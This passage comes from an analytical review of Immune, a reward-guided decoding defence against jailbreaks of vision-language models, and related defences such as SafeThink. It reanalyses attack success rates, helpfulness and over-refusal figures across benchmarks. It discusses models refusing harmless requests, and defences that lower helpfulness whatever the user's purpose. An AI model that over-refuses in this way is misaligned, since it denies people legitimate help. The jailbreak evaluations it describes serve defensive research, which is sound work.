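Theorem 1 doesn't limit the damage to helpfulness. A policy that answers every request with an apology could have a perfect safety reward and would be ideal by the theorem's standard. The KL penalty discourages such behaviour, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

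The filter in *Value-Filtered Decoding* comes with a limit of this sort. It estimates the probability that the answer will turn out safe if the base model continues from each candidate token, and rejects the token if that probability is below a threshold c. Tokens above the threshold keep their relative probabilities, whereas Immune reweights the candidates whenever their Q values differ. An unnecessary intervention is one that disturbs an answer the base model would have finished safely. For a prompt that the base model answers safely with probability p, the chance of one is at most

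$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the base model is safe 95% of the time and c = 0.5, the bound is 5.3%. Lowering c to 0.2 reduces it to 1.3% but lets more risky tokens through. The proof uses the fact that, as the base model writes, the next token on average neither raises nor lowers the true probability of a safe ending. An answer that ends safely is therefore unlikely to have looked very unsafe along the way.

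The formula requires exact probabilities, so in practice the method sets c using a held-out collection of safe answers. The limit then holds on average for prompts like those in the collection, and the measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the chosen target. The limit could fail if what users ask changes suddenly. An unnecessary intervention isn't always harmful, since the replacement may be just as helpful.

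In experiments on three text models, with random noise added to the probability estimates, the filter produced more harmless answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. This result is less impressive because controlled decoding ran at a very weak setting. Its weight of 0.2 on a score between 0 and 1 could change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. A stronger reason to prefer the filter is that it explicitly limits how much it disturbs safe answers, whereas someone deploying Immune would have to measure that disturbance themselves.

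### Preference training compared with Immune

Ghosal and colleagues also directly tested their claim about training. They compared Immune on Qwen-VL with a version trained with direct preference optimisation, using JailBreakV-28K with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The figures for each type of prompt are averages over the four kinds of image.

| Model | Template | Persuasion | Logic | Published average |
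|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 51.2 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 22.99 |
| Preference-trained Qwen-VL | 40.4 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 18.07 |
| Immune, Mudgal estimate of Q | 35.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 15.32 |
| Immune, Chakraborty estimate of Q | 26.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.10 |
| Immune, authors' own version | 17.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.58 |

Ghosal and colleagues gave Immune the trained model's implicit reward so both methods would use the same preferences. They report a 2.75-point improvement, the difference between 18.07% and 15.32%. They don't specify which reward produced the 8.58%. If that version used their usual external safety reward, its lead comes partly from a better source of safety judgements, and we can't conclude from it that steering beats training. The 15.32% and 12.10% are safer to compare with 18.07%.

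The Mudgal version's 2.75-point lead over preference training may be too high. The published averages for the original and preference-trained models are about a point above the averages of each model's twelve results, which are 22.11% and 17.11%. The published averages for the Mudgal and Chakraborty versions match the averages of their twelve results. With the recalculated averages, the Mudgal version's lead is about 1.8 points.

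The Mudgal version's lead over preference training was also inconsistent. With noise images, it did worse than preference training on persuasion prompts (4.61% against 3.76%) and logic prompts (8.92% against 6.67%). With generated images, it was marginally worse on logic prompts (4.10% against 4.05%). The Chakraborty version had a more convincing lead, mostly from template prompts, but it was also slightly worse on persuasion and logic prompts with noise images. Only the paper's own version beat preference training in all twelve combinations of prompt and image.

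The preference-trained model was not a strong example of safety training. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, had GPT-4V score answers to about 82,400 instructions for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In each pair, the answer with the higher average score became the preferred one. A harmful answer with scores of 5, 5 and 1 would therefore beat a refusal with scores of 1, 3 and 5. Most instructions were about understanding images, and only a subset were meant to provoke unsafe answers. Many jailbreaks still worked after this general-purpose training, but a model trained specifically on jailbreaks might have done much better.

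If α equals the β in the implicit reward, the ideal whole-answer version of Immune's rule reproduces the preference-trained model exactly, and a smaller α amplifies the effect of the training. Steering with this reward could therefore outperform the trained model just by applying the same preferences more strongly, and a developer might achieve the same by training with a weaker penalty.

The KL figures give some evidence against that explanation. The average divergence from the base model on MM-Vet prompts was 5.23 for Immune and 5.84 for the preference-trained model, so Immune's lower attack success didn't come with a larger departure on these ordinary questions. But the figures don't cover jailbreak prompts, where the two methods may differ more, and Ghosal and colleagues don't specify which version of Immune they measured. It is also hard to judge whether 5.23 is low. *Controlled Decoding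 from Language Models* treats a divergence above 10 as a sign of overfitting to the reward, but that threshold is for whole answers, and Ghosal and colleagues describe their figures as token-level.

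## Measured safety and helpfulness

In the best-known result for Immune, Ghosal and colleagues report that it lowers the success rate of text-based jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 "by 57.82% and 16.78%" compared with the undefended model and the best rival defence, respectively.

These are probably percentage points, because Ghosal and colleagues report other differences that way. They write that Immune reduces attack success by 13.12% compared with AdaShield, which is the difference between rates of 11.51% and 24.63%. The relative reduction would be 53%. They also describe the 2.75-point lead over preference training as a percentage. The wording still allows a relative reading, in which 42% of the attacks that worked before would still work.

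If the headline figures are also percentage points, attacks succeeded at least 57.82% of the time against the undefended model and at most 42.18% of the time against Immune. The best rival defence would have achieved 41.04 points of that 57.82-point reduction, or 71%. The remaining 16.78 points are still a substantial gain, and a better measure of what Immune adds for someone who would otherwise use another defence.

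### Safety and helpfulness together

Ghosal and colleagues also give an average attack success rate for each defence, alongside its score on MM-Vet, the test of ordinary visual ability:

| Defence | Average attack success (%) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.56 | 34.07 |
| CoCA | 35.03 | 31.25 |
| AdaShield | 24.63 | 27.25 |
| Immune | 11.51 | 33.75 |

Immune has the lowest attack success rate and barely lowers the model's score on ordinary questions. The score falls by 0.32 points, equivalent to less than one of the test's 218 questions, compared with 6.82 points, or about 15 questions, for AdaShield. AdaShield is faster, but it lowers the score by a fifth and still lets through about twice as many attacks as Immune.

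The MM-Vet score also shows that Immune doesn't garble answers to ordinary questions. It could still garble answers to jailbreak prompts, where the reward model counteracts what the base model would otherwise write much more strongly.

MM-Vet can't show over-refusal, because its everyday questions are unlikely to make Immune intervene. A defence that refused every question about chemicals, medicines or knives could still get nearly the same MM-Vet score, even though it would turn away a parent who photographs a shelf of cleaning products and asks which ones are dangerous to mix.

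### Weaker results on MM-SafetyBench

Ghosal and colleagues report results for six of MM-SafetyBench's 13 categories in the main paper and the other seven in the supplement: economic harm, political lobbying, privacy violation, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions. Each of these seven categories has three kinds of image, which gives 21 attack success rates for each model and defence.

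Many of these rates are of little use for judging a defence, because the undefended model never failed. Of the 84 rates for the four undefended models, 30 are zero, including 13 of the 21 for MiniGPT-4-13B. The judge, GPT-4, also seems to have been more lenient than the benchmark's rules, under which LLaVA-1.5-7B failed most of the financial questions even without an image. With GPT-4 as judge, the undefended LLaVA-1.5 failed between 0% and 7.44% of them, depending on the image.

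The published averages differ from the plain means of the 21 rates in their rows. The table below compares the two, in per cent.

| Model | None, mean | AdaShield, mean | Immune, mean | AdaShield, published | Immune, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 6.04 | 4.11 | 1.18 | 2.08 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13.92 | 2.30 | 1.73 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3.38 | 2.92 | 2.55 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
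| MiniGPT-4-13B | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.46 | 1.09 | 0.49 |

Giving the categories different weights is unlikely to explain the gap. On MiniGPT-4-13B with Immune, attacks in the economic harm category succeeded 18.2% of the time on average. For the overall average to be 0.49%, that category's weight would have to be below 3%, instead of the one-seventh it would have under equal weighting.

The recalculated means still put Immune ahead on three models, but AdaShield is ahead by 0.29 points on MiniGPT-4-13B. That difference is too small to show that AdaShield is better there, since it comes to about eight answers out of 2,700 if these categories are of average size for the benchmark. But it undermines the claim that Immune consistently outperforms the other defences. Immune did worse than no defence in one case, typographic attacks about economic harm on MiniGPT-4-13B, which succeeded 22.13% of the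 time with Immune and 16.19% without it.

Immune did much better where the undefended model was vulnerable. On privacy questions that combined a picture with typography, it cut the attack success rate from 44.95% to 8.80% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 62.56% to 12.65% on LLaVA-1.5. On privacy questions with typography alone, the undefended LLaVA-1.6 had a rate of 19.22%, which AdaShield raised to 39.16% and Immune lowered to 4.62%.

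Ghosal's later doctoral dissertation, *Steering Generative AI on the Fly*, describes Immune as reducing attack success "by 30-60% across five models and four benchmarks". That range may hold for each benchmark as a whole, but it doesn't fit these seven categories. A reduction of 30 percentage points was impossible, because mean attack success without a defense was never above 14%. In relative terms, attack success fell by over 80% on the LLaVA models but by only 24% and 18% on the two MiniGPT-4 models.

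### Static tests only

All of these results come from static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks not adapted to the defence. Ghosal and colleagues write that Immune's performance against dynamic attacks, such as iterative ones or ones that use access to the model's internals, "remains to be seen". They also did not test defence-aware attacks, designed by someone who knows which defence is in place, so the average of 11.51% applies to attackers who aren't expecting Immune.

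### Harmless questions about dangerous scenes

Other researchers have since run versions of Immune on newer models and different kinds of test. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method, SafeCoDe, in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*. That paper is a retitled revision of *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety*, which reimplemented Immune with GPT-4o as the reward model.

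They used two tests, neither of which consists of jailbreaks. MSSBench pairs a harmless-sounding question with two pictures, one safe and one unsafe. For example, asking how to practise a golf swing is fine on a lawn but not in a crowded office. The model should answer in the first case and refuse or warn in the second. Half the cases are unsafe, so a model that always answers gets 50%. Some cases are conversations, and in others the model acts as an assistant that carries out tasks in the scene.

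MOSSBench measures over-refusal directly, which MM-Vet can't do. It has 300 harmless requests whose pictures or wording might cause alarm, and the score is the percentage that the model rejects. These are the results with and without Immune, in per cent:

| Model | MSSBench accuracy, none | MSSBench accuracy, Immune | MOSSBench rejections, none | MOSSBench rejections, Immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
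| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.76 | 49.51 | 7.33 | 10.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.29 | 53.03 | 5.02 | 6.33 |
| Idefics-9B | 50.76 | 57.44 | 18.33 | 30.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.39 | 54.26 | 23.67 | 7.67 |

Immune barely changed accuracy on three of the models. On Idefics, the improvement came from the task-based cases, where accuracy on unsafe scenes rose from 2.91% to 46.11%. In conversations, that accuracy fell slightly, from 5.50% to 3.51%. Idefics also rejected nearly a third of the harmless requests with Immune, up from less than a fifth.

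The large drop in rejections on Qwen3-VL-32B is surprising for a method that rewards safety. GPT-4o might have been good at recognising unnecessary refusals, but there was no similar drop on the other three models. Immune's rejection rates on Qwen3-VL-32B are also identical, in all three of MOSSBench's groups, to those of a defence that paraphrases the user's request. That could be a coincidence or a copying error, so this result is weak evidence that Immune reduces over-refusal.

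SafeCoDe did better, with accuracy between 62.23% and 74.08% and fewer rejections than the undefended model in all four cases. It asks GPT-4o once whether the request is safe in that scene, then raises or lowers the probability of refusal words during the first few tokens. It also compares the model's predictions for the real picture and a noisy copy to find the tokens that depend on what the picture shows. Both methods used GPT-4o, so a stronger judge alone can't explain SafeCoDe's lead. However, Liu, Xu and colleagues designed SafeCoDe specifically for this kind of problem.

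The version of Immune in these tests uses the original's basic rule, but replaces the estimated reward for the finished answer with GPT-4o's score for the partial one. Liu, Xu and colleagues say that using GPT-4o follows the original set-up, but Ghosal and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge finished answers, not to guide generation. Another passage in the SafeCoDe paper describes Immune as retrieving safety examples from a small memory, which is a different method. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence about Immune as published. They are more useful as a warning that a general-purpose model can be a poor substitute for a suitable reward model.

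### Conversations with an unsafe purpose

In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Immune on conversations, where a single message may not reveal what the user wants. They wrote conversations with three user turns, based on 752 photographs of everyday scenes. Each unsafe conversation is paired with a safe one that differs in only one turn.

The harmful and harmless versions of each escalation conversation share the first two turns, and the third reveals the purpose. In the context-switch conversations, the purpose is clear from the first turn and the later questions are the same in both versions. For example, a user looking at a picture of a cliff might ask which rocks could give way. The model should refuse if the user first asked where to push someone off, but answer if the user first asked about safety precautions.

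The base model was Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, for safety awareness in unsafe conversations and for helpfulness in safe ones. Safety awareness means recognising the danger, but not refusing before there is any sign of it. Unjustified refusals in safe conversations counted as unhelpful.

| Defence | Escalation, safety | Escalation, helpfulness | Context switch, safety | Context switch, helpfulness |
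|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| Immune | 2.46 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| Self-Exam | 3.16 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 3.62 |
| CoT+Agg | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.66 | 2.76 |
| AdaShield-Adapt | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 3.64 |
| DPP | 3.74 | 3.57 | 4.05 | 3.84 |

Self-Exam prompts the model to check its own answer for harm. CoT+Agg has the model reason step by step several times and combines the results. DPP adds the same text to every request. An automated search chose this text in advance to encourage refusals of harmful requests and useful answers to others. Ghosal and colleagues compared Immune with a single fixed AdaShield prompt rather than AdaShield-Adapt, which selects a warning to suit each request.

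Immune raised safety by only 0.04 points in the escalation conversations. This may be noise, because scores typically varied by a few hundredths of a point when Liu, Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring for five models without defences. In the context-switch conversations, safety rose by 0.66 points but helpfulness fell by 0.88. The later questions are the same in the safe and unsafe versions, so this pattern suggests that Immune made the model more cautious about them whatever the user's purpose. The scores alone don't show how much of the lost helpfulness came from refusals and how much from vague or poor answers.

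The two defences that only change the prompt did better than Immune on both measures. In Ghosal and colleagues' results, by contrast, AdaShield was less safe and much less helpful than Immune. The difference may be partly because newer models follow written warnings better than the open models of 2023 did, and partly because the AdaShield prompts were improved.

The prompts also lowered accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions about what the user wanted. On unsafe context-switch conversations, accuracy fell from 76.20% to 51.30% with AdaShield-Adapt and to 54.02% with DPP, while it rose to 81.95% with Immune. However, Immune lowered accuracy on true-or-false questions about the same type of conversation from 76.93% to 68.32%, so it isn't clear that it improved the model's understanding.

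Liu, Kim and colleagues describe Immune as decoding guided by a reward model, which matches the original in outline. A close match would also require a suitable reward model and a weight tuned to its scale. The first author also led the SafeCoDe study, and if both teams used the GPT-4o version, the two sets of results share a weakness. Even so, MM-Vet would not detect this kind of drop in helpfulness, so it is worth testing for before using Immune in a chat product.

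### SafeThink

Several of Immune's creators have since developed a different defence for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, found that training for reasoning can undo much of a model's safety training. On Hades, a set of image-based jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% of the time against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

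SafeThink scores each reasoning step with a safety model, Llama Guard 3 in the main experiments. If the score is not above a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again. Immune reweights every token in favour of safety, whereas SafeThink intervenes only when a step fails this check, which is meant to make answers safe enough without making them more cautious than necessary.

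The inserted words also help when none of the model's own suggestions is safe enough. Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 possible next steps from jailbroken models, but even the safest fell below the threshold. After adding the phrase, they needed only two samples to reach it. Immune can also be left without a safe option because it considers only the model's top k tokens, but this experiment tested whole reasoning steps and doesn't show how often that happens with Immune.

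The researchers chose the phrase by asking GPT-4 for short corrections to unsafe reasoning and testing the suggestions. "Wait, think again" did little, while phrases that mentioned safety worked much better. The 500 examples used for this came from the same four benchmarks as the final tests. The researchers kept them separate from the test examples, but the phrase may still work better against these attacks than against unfamiliar ones.

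SafeThink reduced average attack success from 44.01% to 5.30%, compared with 31.75% for ZS-SafePath, a defence that starts the reasoning with a fixed safety phrase. The model answered each attack three times, and the attack counted as successful if any answer or chain of thought was harmful. Average accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, fell only from 63.51% to 63.46%. Answers took 1% to 7% longer, a smaller slowdown than Immune caused on any of the four models on which it was timed.

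Most of SafeThink's benefit came from intervening early in the reasoning. When Ghosal and colleagues limited it to the first few steps, attack success fell sharply within three steps, and often within two, then levelled off. They argue that a jailbroken model forms its harmful plan early and then works out the details. They tested this on three combinations of model and benchmark, so it may not hold for every attack. Immune steers the whole answer, but this result suggests that a defence doesn't have to.

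The comparison of SafeThink with other defences didn't include Immune, so there is no direct evidence about which is safer on the same model. Like MM-Vet, MathVista doesn't test how a defence treats harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its mathematical questions are unlikely to make SafeThink intervene.
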